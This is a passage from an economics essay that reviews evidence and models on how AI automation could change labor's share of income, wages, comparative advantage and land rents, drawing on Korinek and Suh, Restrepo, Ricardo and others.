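These findings can't all be fully correct, since the shares of the decline they attribute to each cause would add up to well over 100 percent. The causes overlap, partly because a firm with excellent software may automate tasks, gain market share and move factories abroad at the same time. Differences between countries are also evidence against explanations that rely only on technology. All rich countries could buy the same machines, yet labor's share rose slightly after 1995 in the eleven other countries that Autor and Kausik studied. So although automation probably contributed to the past decline, that decline is weak evidence that automation will push labor's share to zero.

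The latest fall in labor's share also has a mix of possible causes. Baker (2026) reports in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* that after-tax corporate profits reached 12.2 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 5.8 percent in 2000. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303 percent in computers and electronics, but by 590 percent in fossil fuels, where AI is an unlikely explanation. Even in electronics, AI may be lowering labor's share mainly because chip makers can charge high prices, rather than because AI is doing workers' jobs.

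### Has AI begun to affect pay and hiring?

The timing of the recent decline in labor's share suggests that AI isn't the main cause, though Phillips mentions that some researchers think AI is already squeezing pay. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who finds that the rate of return on capital shifted upward around the pandemic, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, likewise argues that the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, is less sure and lists early effects of AI among several possible reasons why businesses are producing more with about the same hours of work.

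The national job figures show no wave of displacement. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.03 percent in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, and that 80.7 percent of people of prime working age had a job. Payroll employment fell by 6,000, which Berger treats as ordinary noise. He expects employment growth to stay low and unemployment to keep falling into early 2027.

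National averages could still hide an effect on people just starting work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for one using records that ADP, the largest American payroll company, keeps on millions of workers. They compared occupations that AI could affect heavily, such as software development and customer service, with those it could affect less. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay hardly changed for any age group.

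Something other than AI may have affected the same occupations. Technology companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm to remove any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally, and they got similar results when they excluded technology firms. They also used the Anthropic Economic Index, a record of the tasks people give to the company's Claude models, to separate occupations where people mostly delegate work to AI from those where people mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell only in the first group. This makes AI a more plausible cause, although the evidence doesn't come from a randomized experiment.

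In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including teaching, accounting and software development, and linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with workers who hadn't, before and after the chatbots arrived. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, but the estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than one percent.

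The Danish result is the stronger evidence about the average worker, since it links workers' actual use of AI to their earnings. The American result is more informative about the youngest workers. The two are compatible, because a loss confined to one age group can be too small to see in an average. Neither is strong evidence about the effects of AI in late 2026, because the Danish surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI to draft text or answer questions, and the American data end before agents could reliably finish a day's work by themselves.

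Even the American effect is too small to explain the falling labor share. If these young workers earned one percent of all pay, a 13 percent loss of employment would reduce total pay by 0.13 percent, whereas the business labor share fell by 1.6 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The effect on young workers may matter more as a sign of how displacement begins. Firms find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, so automation may first appear as fewer job openings, while unemployment and average wages look healthy for some time.

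### What forecasters expect

Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast only small productivity gains from AI over about a decade, but forecasters' recent record is a reason to treat such forecasts with caution. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July.

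Todd scored forecasts of AI's abilities and sales, which are only two of the things a wage forecast depends on. An economist can badly underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about productivity over the next decade if firms are slow to reorganize their work. But someone who predicts small effects because they think AI can't do most jobs is relying on the kind of judgment that has recently been wrong most often.

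### Observations that would separate the accounts

A falling labor share fits both an ordinary forecast of automation and gradual disempowerment equally well. It also fits rising market power. Other observations would better distinguish between the three.

Household consumption has so far kept up with output. Since 1960, labor's share of American business income has fallen by more than ten percentage points, while consumer spending has risen from around 60 percent of GDP to 67.9 percent in 2024. So the partial version of claim 1 that has already happened has not led to the weak form of claim 2, at least when we measure what households command by their consumption. If consumption fell far behind output and stayed there, that would be a break with the past. A brief fall would be weak evidence, because a boom in building data centers lowers the consumption share even if the data centers later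 serve consumers. Statisticians would also need to track households that live mainly from work separately, since high spending by owners of capital could keep the total up while everyone else cut back.

Evidence about who directs spending would help test claim 3, the transfer of decisions. A survey could ask firms what fraction of their purchases and investments AI systems make without a person's approval, how often managers reverse those decisions, and how much the reversals cost. If firms delegated widely but managers often reversed decisions at little cost, that would fit ordinary automation. If managers almost never reversed them because doing so would cost the firm too much, that would support the disempowerment account, even if wages were still rising.

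Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, has proposed tracking whether capital is becoming self-replicating, and he discusses how to measure this in an interview with Forethought, a research organization. For example, a workshop with ten machines and ten workers might build five new machines a year. If doubling the machines but not the workers raises output only to six, the workshop still depends heavily on people. If output doubles to ten, machines can multiply without them. A test for a whole economy would have to include the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply the workshop, because labor may remain essential somewhere in the chain. Offshoring and market power can lower labor's share without making capital self-replicating, so self-replication would be strong evidence that machines were replacing workers. It would not show who owned the machines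 or who decided what they built.

Assessing claim 5 requires looking at necessities separately, because real wages are usually calculated with a single consumer price index, in which cheaper electronics can offset more expensive food and rent. If AI systems began to outbid people for land and energy, the first sign would be housing, food and electricity costs rising relative to the incomes of poorer households, possibly while the average real wage was also rising.

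## What would people earn if AI could do every task?

Economists have measured wages only in economies where many tasks needed people. Theory is therefore the only guide to what people might earn alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task people do. Korinek and Suh find that wages would collapse. Restrepo finds that wages would stay positive while labor's share of income goes to zero. The two models predict nearly the same outcome, even though these findings sound like opposites.

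### Why wages could collapse before full automation

Korinek and Suh split work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing when students look lost. Korinek and Suh then rank the tasks by how much computing a machine needs for each, which has little to do with how hard people find them. Adding two numbers takes a machine one operation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great many. Machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, and that level rises as computing improves.

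Acemoglu and Restrepo rely on new tasks to restore labor's share of income. Korinek and Suh argue that when work is split this finely, new jobs only recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer decides what she wants, writes a request, reads the answer and judges it, and people did all of these things long before chatbots. If they are right, a machine that can do every small task can also do every job invented later.

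In the model, machines and people are equally good at any task that both can do, and tasks are gross complements. If machines can do a fraction $\Phi$ of the tasks, and labor is still scarce, output is

$$Y = A\left[\Phi^{1/\sigma}K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\Phi)^{1/\sigma}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labor, $A$ is the level of technology and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies the formula to one of the cases that they plot, with ten units of capital for each unit of labor and an elasticity of 0.2. Technology is set to 1.

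| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Nearly 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first almost all the gains go to workers, because machines are plentiful and each task they take over frees people for work that only people can do. Once machines can do more than 82 percent of tasks, displaced workers crowd into so few remaining tasks that the wage falls. By the time machines can do 91 percent of tasks, the wage has lost 85 percent of its value.

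Wages stop falling once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or 91 percent, because people supply one eleventh of all the capital and labor in this economy. Once fewer than one eleventh of the tasks need a person, some people have to take work that machines can also do, where they earn no more than a unit of capital earns. Any worker can do any task in the basic model, so competition pulls everyone's wage down to that level. A lower elasticity between tasks would raise the peak wage but wouldn't change this threshold.

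### The race between automation and saving

The table is too pessimistic because it holds capital fixed. Automation gives people a reason to build more machines, as it did on the island. With 20 units of capital per unit of labor instead of ten, wages would reach the bottom only when machines could do 95 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

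How the race ends depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how much extremely complex work there is. If the human brain's finite computing power puts a ceiling on the complexity of human work, machines reach the ceiling at some date, and wages collapse however much people save. If there is no ceiling, machines might take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year without ever finishing. The speed then decides the outcome. In the authors' numerical illustration, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run, which gives these results:

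- If machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages collapse.
- Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow forever, but more slowly than output.
- At 9 percent or less, wages grow as fast as output, and labor keeps a stable share of income.

The paper states that labor's share of output converges to one in the middle case, but its growth rates imply that the share goes to zero. If machines take over 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 12 percent and output by 18 percent, so wages are a shrinking share of output. As in Zeira's model, labor's share goes to zero while wages keep rising, but here this happens even though machines never take over every task.

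Korinek and Suh also simulate scenarios that start from a labor share of 66 percent. When machines take over one percent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow at about 2 percent a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. When machines can do every task within 20 years, wages start at about 1.4, rise slightly, and then collapse to 0.5 shortly before full automation, while output growth settles at 18 percent a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

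In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse there too, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once people have built enough machines to make labor scarce again. Kulveit and colleagues left this scenario out of the wage chart they based on these simulations.

Two extensions to the model push wages in opposite directions. The first adds an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that earns 10 percent of income. Extra machines become less and less useful without more of that input, so even in the slow scenario wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25. The second extension lets AI speed up research, which improves technology, so wages can rise again even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate but don't combine them in one model, so the long-run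 direction of wages remains open.

A government could prevent the collapse in wages by limiting automation. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who cares only about wages would start doing so in year 14, and wages would then grow exponentially. But the economy would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. The model's single household owns all the capital, so it would lose far more from the lower output than it gained in wages. The policy could appeal only to workers who own few machines and don't expect a share of what the machines produce.

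### Restrepo's economy, where compute can replace anyone

In Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (October 2025), the amount of each kind of work that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the work people do, $Q$ is the compute assigned to it and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. If people write three reports, and firms assign 20 units of compute to a report that takes five, the economy gets seven reports.

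The paper assumes that AGI arrives, so $\alpha$ becomes finite for every kind of work and eventually stabilizes, and that total compute grows without limit. Neither assumption requires AI to do the work with little compute. A machine therapist might need an enormous amount of compute to make up for its lack of a human touch, in which case $\alpha$ is very large and people may keep the job. For physical work, "compute" also includes the energy to run machines.

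Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work and its value both stay bounded. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

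To see how the results follow, imagine a town of ten workers whose only product is delivered meals. In an hour, each worker can cook one meal or deliver one. Without AI, five people cook and five deliver, so the town gets five meals an hour, or half a meal per worker. Once AGI arrives, machines can cook a meal with five units of compute and deliver one with 20.

Every meal needs both cooking and delivery, so both are bottlenecks, and as compute grows, machines must eventually do some of each. If the town left all deliveries to its ten workers, it could never get more than ten meals an hour. One more delivery would become extremely valuable compared with the 20 units of compute it takes, so someone would buy the compute to do it. Restrepo's first proposition is that machines eventually do some of the work in every bottleneck in the economy, so people and AI can't split the bottlenecks between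 them by comparative advantage.

The ten workers can still be useful. Each one saves the town five units of compute an hour by cooking, or 20 by delivering, so they all deliver. Together they are worth 200 units of compute. A delivered meal takes 25 units in total, so with $Q$ units of actual compute the town produces

$$Y = \frac{1}{25}\,(Q + 200)$$

meals an hour. People and compute now add together, whereas before AGI they multiplied each other's output in many economic models. Restrepo's second proposition gives the general version, in which output is proportional to compute plus the compute equivalent of human labor, with a bounded extra amount from supplementary work. By the third, output in the long run grows at the same rate as compute.

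An hour of a worker's labor adds 20 units of compute, or 0.8 meals, and she earns that amount. This is the fourth proposition, that wages converge to the value of the compute that would replace the worker. Supplementary workers earn less. Suppose the town also has a singer who can't cook or drive, and a machine could match an hour of his singing for 20 units of compute. If diners will give up 0.6 meals for the hour, he keeps his job and earns 0.6. If they would give up 0.9, the machine would undercut him at 0.8. A job can stay unautomated because it pays badly, so people who keep such jobs don't share in the growth.

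The fifth proposition is that labor's share goes to zero. Without the singer, the town's figures are as follows.

| Compute, compared with human labor | Meals per hour | Wage | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (200 units) | 16 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 10 times (2,000 units) | 88 | 0.8 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 times (200,000 units) | 8,008 | 0.8 | 0.1% |

In general, if compute is ten times the compute equivalent of all human labor, labor's share is at most one eleventh. If it is 1,000 times, all ten workers could quit and the town's output would fall only from 8,008 meals an hour to 8,000, which is what the paper's title refers to.

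Labor's share is also one eleventh in the last row of the earlier table, where capital was ten times labor. After the collapse, output in Korinek and Suh's model is $A(K+L)$, which is the town's formula with a different label for the machines. In both models, people earn the value of the machine that would replace them. The wage in the earlier table ends exactly where it was before there were any machines, so whether it has "collapsed" depends on which earlier wage it is compared with. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computers, which makes the outcome look much better for workers.

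### How low is the value of the compute?

A positive wage could still be very small. In *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, Zhu (2026) roughly estimates the wage ceiling for office work that AI can fully take over. In 2024 and 2025, an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2, and Zhu assumes that a frontier model needs roughly one such hour to do an hour of a skilled professional's work. Zhu then varies the chip's price and people's relative productivity, and gets a ceiling of $1 to $10 an hour.

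These figures are illustrative, and the price of chips would change. If a chip rented for 2 dollars could replace an hour of a lawyer's time, law firms would bid for chips until the rent rose or manufacturers built many more. The calculation still shows that wages could fall catastrophically even if they "converge to the value of compute".

It is also hard to say when labor's share would become tiny. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second, so the world's eight billion brains perform roughly $10^{26}$ to $10^{28}$. (Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, mistakenly gives $10^{18}$ as the total for all human brains.) The world's computers performed about $10^{21}$ operations per second, according to a 2023 estimate, and might reach $10^{54}$ in the very long run. By these estimates, human brains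 together had at least 80,000 times the computing power of the world's computers in 2023. But the number of operations a brain performs is a poor guide to the compute needed to do that person's job, as the example of adding two numbers shows, and AI might need far less.

### Smooth and jagged transitions

The path to AGI depends on whether compute or algorithms are in short supply. Suppose the town already has 2,000 units of compute, but its machines can only cook. All ten workers deliver, the town gets ten meals an hour, and most of the compute sits idle. Because there is more compute than the town can use, compute is free, and the workers receive the full value of the meals, or one meal each per hour. Then someone writes software that lets the machines deliver. Output rises from ten meals an hour to 88, and the wage immediately falls from 1 meal an hour to 0.8.

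Restrepo calls this an algorithm-binding transition. People whose skills AI can't yet replace earn a premium because they are scarce, and they lose it suddenly when AI learns the last of their tasks. Until then, each new AI skill can raise or lower their wages.

In a compute-binding transition, the town has the software first and then has to accumulate the compute to run it. Machines take over cooking before delivery because cooking needs less compute. The wage rises from 0.5 to 0.8 but never reaches 1, because compute always has another use and so is never free. In a larger economy with many skills, some workers' wages fall for a while as machines take over their easier tasks, but the changes are gradual and total wages keep rising.

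Korinek and Suh are less optimistic about scarce compute. Their model also includes ordinary capital, such as buildings and older machines. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a batch of tasks, wages fall and the owners of ordinary capital gain as compute accumulates. Wages recover only after compute has taken over the whole batch. So a shortage of compute slows the change, but it doesn't guarantee that workers gain at each step.

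Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the algorithm-binding case. He points to the high pay of electricians and other tradespeople, noting that construction workers on data centers earn about 32 percent more than those on other projects. This is weak evidence for his reading, because firms pay the premium to build more compute quickly, which suggests that compute is scarce too.

### What the discussants objected to

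Restrepo wrote the paper for a conference volume of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization. In a published response, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise the framework but dispute several of its assumptions.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace every kind of work. For example, people watch athletes because the athletes are human, so no amount of compute could produce the same thing. Restrepo replies in his conference slides, *We Won't Be Missed*, that work with purely cultural value is unlikely to be a bottleneck, and that even an infinitely valued art would support growing wages for only a select few. Thompson and colleagues concede that growth doesn't require AI to do everything, as long as it can do a set of tasks that lets output expand forever while the value of the remaining tasks stays bounded.

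A more damaging objection concerns constant returns to scale. Restrepo assumes that doubling compute and labor doubles output, but an economy may also need rare earth minerals or other things that nobody can make more of. In Korinek and Suh's extension with such a fixed factor, the number of machines eventually stops growing, so labor's share settles above zero, contrary to claim 1. But workers don't benefit, because with the parameters of the simulations the wage falls to 0.14, compared with 0.5 without the fixed factor.

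Thompson and colleagues also question whether AGI would make workers better off than they are in today's economy, which is already partly automated. In the town, workers earn 0.5 meals without AI, 1 when machines can only cook, and 0.8 when machines can do everything. Going from partial to full automation therefore lowers their earnings, though they still earn more than they would without AI.

They add that if the owners of AI become rich enough to dominate politics, workers may no longer receive their marginal product. This is close to the disempowerment argument. The wage formula assumes competitive markets, so it doesn't account for owners who can change the rules.

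Finally, they object that the model assumes compute will keep growing. If compute stopped growing, labor's share of income would stop falling. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year around 2000, but by 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. A study of computer vision found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

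Another part of this objection is now weaker. Thompson and colleagues cited the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 as an example of a task that might need vastly more compute. At the time, the best AI system had scored 16 percent and the average person 62 percent. The best AI scores have since risen far above 16 percent. Physical work and the supply of chips remain better reasons to expect a slow transition than the limits of machine reasoning.

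Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that humans "will indeed be missed". In their model, AI lowers the cost of doing work, but checking the work still takes scarce human time. They argue that using AI to check AI gives false confidence because the systems share blind spots. Checking is itself work, so they are disputing the premise that AGI can do all work. If they are right, people who can check AI's output will stay valuable. But firms can profit by skipping the checks, and they warn that measured output could then be enormous without serving what people intended.

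### A vanishing labor share is a standard result

According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), labor's share of income falls toward zero in every canonical model of automation and growth if automation is advanced enough. Forethought lists six papers as examples, including Acemoglu and Restrepo's from 2018, which is better known for showing how new tasks could keep the share stable. The intuition is that if machines can do everything people do and greatly outnumber them, they will earn more for their owners than people earn by working, just as the rest of the world earns more than Italians do.

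The condition "advanced enough" matters because labor can keep a stable share of income if automation is slow and never finishes, as in Korinek and Suh's slow scenario. But if AI will do all work and machines will keep multiplying, claim 1 follows from ordinary economics, so Kulveit and colleagues add nothing to the theory by predicting it. The strong form of claim 2 doesn't follow from claim 1, since the town's wage is 0.8 meals whether labor's share is 50 percent or 0.1 percent.

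Claim 4, that production turns away from what people want, is different because Restrepo's model rules it out by assumption. Thompson and colleagues point out that his production function also measures consumers' welfare, since it covers both how work produces goods and how much satisfaction people get from them. When output grows in this model, people are by definition getting more of what they want.

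## Does comparative advantage protect human workers?

In Restrepo's town, people kept working after machines could do every job, because each hour of human work saved some compute. Some writers are more hopeful because of a related idea, comparative advantage, which is the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else. The opportunity cost of a task is what you could have produced instead in the same time. Someone who is worse than an AI at every task can still have a lower opportunity cost for some of them. These writers hope this will keep people in well-paid work however good AI becomes.

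### What Ricardo showed

David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), imagined two countries that both make cloth and wine. A batch of cloth takes 100 people a year to make in England and 90 people in Portugal. A batch of wine takes 120 people in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at both, but the 90 people it would need for the cloth could make more than a batch of wine instead. It therefore gains by making only wine and buying its cloth from England.

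If England and Portugal each make one batch of cloth and one of wine, they need 390 workers between them. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, they need only 360. Trading a batch of cloth for a batch of wine then saves England 20 workers and Portugal 10.

So both countries can gain from trade, compared with not trading at all, even when one is worse at everything. This doesn't mean that England will be rich, that English wages will stay at last year's level, or that English winemakers will benefit.

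Ricardo also assumed that English investors mostly keep their capital at home, because they distrust foreign governments and feel attached to their own country. If capital moved freely, he wrote, English capitalists would do better to have both the cloth and the wine made in Portugal. This assumption matters a lot for AI because an investor choosing between equipping an office and building a data center has no such reason to favor the office. If data centers pay better, people may end up with worse tools and so produce less, even in the work that suits them best.

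### Why scarce compute might keep people employed

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. The investor still hires the secretary because his time is limited and typing would take him away from making deals.

Smith argues that limited compute puts AI in the investor's position. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would forgo $1,000, so the patient sees the human doctor, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in that job. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this reasoning to radiologists, who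 can keep the work that requires judgment and conversation because the compute needed for it could read thousands of scans instead.

More chips wouldn't change this, according to Smith. A richer society would have more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of using it would keep rising, and people's pay could rise too. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that this outcome is possible but not guaranteed. It requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people, such as compute. Energy isn't such a limit, because people need it too.

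The example works only while there is more engineering worth $2,000 an hour than the available compute can do. Once there is enough compute to read every scan, the next best use for more of it may be talking to the patient. In Restrepo's model, the total value of compute grows without limit, but the value of one more unit settles at a constant. Smith is wrong that the opportunity cost of compute must keep rising, because it depends on the value of one more unit.

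### The same job at ten dollars or one cent

Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the AI could write ten reports and the person could write one, so the person has the comparative advantage in meals. If she spends an hour cooking instead of writing, the AI can cook one fewer meal and write ten more reports. Together they produce as many meals as before and nine more reports.

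Her pay depends on what it costs to rent the AI. If an hour of the AI costs $R$ dollars, a meal cooked by the AI costs $R/100$, and nobody will pay a person more than that for the same meal. Her hourly wage $w$ therefore has a ceiling:

$$w \le \frac{R}{100}$$

| Rent for an hour of AI | Cost of an AI report | Cost of an AI meal | Highest hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1 | $10 | $10 |
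| $100 | 10 cents | $1 | $1 |
| $1 | 0.1 cents | 1 cent | 1 cent |

Ricardo's theorem holds in every row. The person always has the comparative advantage in meals, and total output is higher if she cooks. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an optimistic essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the same objection, that comparative advantage may guarantee that you have work but not that it pays enough to eat.

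At a wage of one cent an hour, an hour's work still buys one meal's worth of cooking, because AI cooking also costs one cent a meal. But workers can afford far less of anything whose price hasn't fallen along with the price of AI. A room that costs $20 a day takes two hours of work at $10 an hour, but 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, at one cent an hour. So whether cheap AI would impoverish workers depends mostly on the things that AI can't make more of.

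### Large partners, copies and the cost of hiring

Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theorem doesn't require the AI to leave all the cooking to people. With two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialize. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

In a simple example, 100 people and one AI serve customers who want ten reports with every meal. The people cook 100 meals an hour and the AI writes 1,000 reports, so they don't compete. With ten AIs, the customers get 550 meals an hour, and the AIs cook 450 of them. With 1,000 AIs, they get 50,050 meals an hour, and people cook only 0.2 percent of them. Cooking is still the best job for a person, but human cooks now have to match the AIs' price. This is why, in Restrepo's model, AI ends up doing some of the work in every bottleneck.

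An AI also differs from the venture capitalist in that a company can copy it. He can't type and negotiate at once, but a company that wants its AI to do both can start a second copy. The company then pays only to run that copy and doesn't have to give up a deal to get the typing done.

AI still has an opportunity cost even though it can be copied, because every copy needs a chip, and Smith is right that the number of chips is limited at any one time. But manufacturers have a reason to build more as long as the rent on a chip exceeds the cost of making and powering it. Competition should eventually bring the rent down close to that cost, which would also lower the ceiling on human wages.

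Smith replies that chips are very hard to make. He cites Rock's Law, the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But a more expensive factory can still lower the cost of computation if its chips are good enough, and computing power per dollar has improved enormously even as factories have become more expensive. Factory costs are a better reason to expect rents to fall slowly than to expect them not to fall.

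*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if essential physical tasks need a lot of compute relative to the supply, people could keep doing them for a long time and keep a positive share of income. The paper presents this as a change to Restrepo's model, but each task in that model can already have its own compute requirement. The extension is therefore a reason to expect a later transition, but it changes the final outcome only if compute stops growing or machines can never do some of the tasks.

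At very low wages, people may not find jobs at all. Someone who cooks for 2,000 hours a year at one cent an hour produces $20 of value. If her workspace, insurance and mistakes cost an employer more than $20 a year, she isn't worth hiring even for free. Ricardo's theorem leaves out these costs. Machines that exchange work in fractions of a second might also lose more by waiting for her than her work is worth. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares workers in this position to horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

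### Could people trade only among themselves?

If working alongside AI paid people less than their old economy did, they could in principle leave and run that economy without AI. Restrepo uses this idea in his sixth proposition to prove that as an economy goes from having no compute through the arrival of AGI, total wages never fall below their starting level.

The proof uses a hypothetical zone without AGI. If a cook and a courier from the previous section's town moved into the zone, they could together produce one meal an hour, as they did before AGI. The rest of the town would lose their contribution, which in a competitive market equals their wages. With full automation, each earns 0.8 meals an hour, so the town would lose 1.6 meals to gain one.

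Restrepo assumes that a competitive economy already uses people and compute to produce as much as possible. Moving people into the zone therefore can't raise total output, so they can't produce more there than they earn outside. If the wage fell to 0.4 meals, the pair would earn 0.8 meals outside the zone but could make one meal inside it, which would contradict the assumption. The option of building the zone sets a floor on total wages even if nobody builds it, but people with particular skills can still lose.

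But Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production also requires other finite resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. The economists Benzell and Fradkin make this one of their main objections in a podcast discussion, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell compares the zone to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest and make tools from the wood, but a powerful AI might already have used the wood. He also notes that the model leaves out the possibility that investors stop building equipment for people because equipment for AI pays better, which is close to the problem Ricardo had with mobile capital.

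Suppose producing one meal an hour also requires a plot of land, and the town has ten plots. Before AGI, the ten workers produce five meals an hour on five plots. The other five are unused, so land is free. With 2,000 units of compute, the workers and machines could cook and deliver 88 meals an hour, but the land limits them to ten. Another worker would add nothing to output, so the wage falls to zero. Compute is also in surplus and earns nothing. The landowners receive all ten meals. A cook and a courier who moved to the zone would still need a plot, and would owe all the meals they produced in rent.

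This example is extreme because no amount of work can get more than one meal from a plot. On real farmland, more labor or better seed raises the harvest, so wages would fall less abruptly. But the example still shows that people can't always return to their old wages by refusing to deal with AI.

### Who owns the land?

Restrepo has two answers. The first is that he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. This is more plausible for energy than for building land in the middle of a city, since people use far less than one percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

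Restrepo's other answer is that the combined income from labor and fixed resources would still rise. The proof is the same as before, except that people take their share of the land into the zone with them. In the town, wages and land rents together rise from five meals an hour to ten. He concludes that AGI can't make us collectively worse off, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor."

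The "we" in that sentence includes many people who have their own labor but own no land. Restrepo's result holds whether each of the ten workers owns a plot or a single landlord owns all ten. In the first case, each worker gets one meal an hour, twice as much as before AGI. In the second, the landlord gets ten meals an hour and the workers get none.

Taxing half the landlord's rent and sharing the revenue among the workers would give each of them half a meal, the same as they earned before AGI. Korinek and Stiglitz's chapter explains that such a tax is unusually attractive because the amount of land is fixed, so taxing it doesn't reduce production. The problem is therefore easy to solve economically, but a landlord who also controlled the town council could block the tax.

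### How wages could fall below subsistence

In a later chapter of the book in which he set out comparative advantage, Ricardo withdrew his earlier view that machinery benefits every class. One of his examples has workers competing with horses for food. A farmer who employs 100 workers finds that he would earn more by giving the food of 50 of them to horses. The farmer gains, but the workers are worse off unless his income grows enough to employ the men as well as the horses.

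Horses later lost a similar competition to motor vehicles. Smith observes that they still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the city land they occupied and the human work of looking after them had become more valuable in other uses. He fears that AI could bid up the price of energy in the same way, until people can't afford fuel or food.

*The economics of transformative AI*, a lecture by Korinek, puts this possibility in a longer history. For most of the past, land was scarce and people were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution made labor the scarce input, and AI could reverse that by making labor reproducible.

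Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gives a simple formula for the reversal:

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c}, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is the level of technology, $K$ is capital, $W$ is land and $L$ is labor, including AI workers. The wage is what one more unit of labor adds to output, $aY/L$. If labor and capital both grow by a factor of $m$ while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by $m^{-c}$.

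If land earns 10 percent of income, a thousandfold increase in labor and capital halves the wage. Technology would have to double to offset this. But the rent on land rises about 500-fold, so an hour's wage rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology doesn't change that, because in this formula it raises wages and rents by the same percentage. A worker might therefore be able to afford more of nearly everything except a place to live. Korinek and Stiglitz make a similar point about housing, that people can lose out to competition for land even if their wages buy the same amount of manufactured goods.

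In the preindustrial economy, when wages fell below what people needed to live, the population shrank, labor became scarcer and wages recovered. Barnett argues that this floor under wages disappears if AI systems can replace people. AI systems could keep multiplying as long as their work covers their running costs, which may be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

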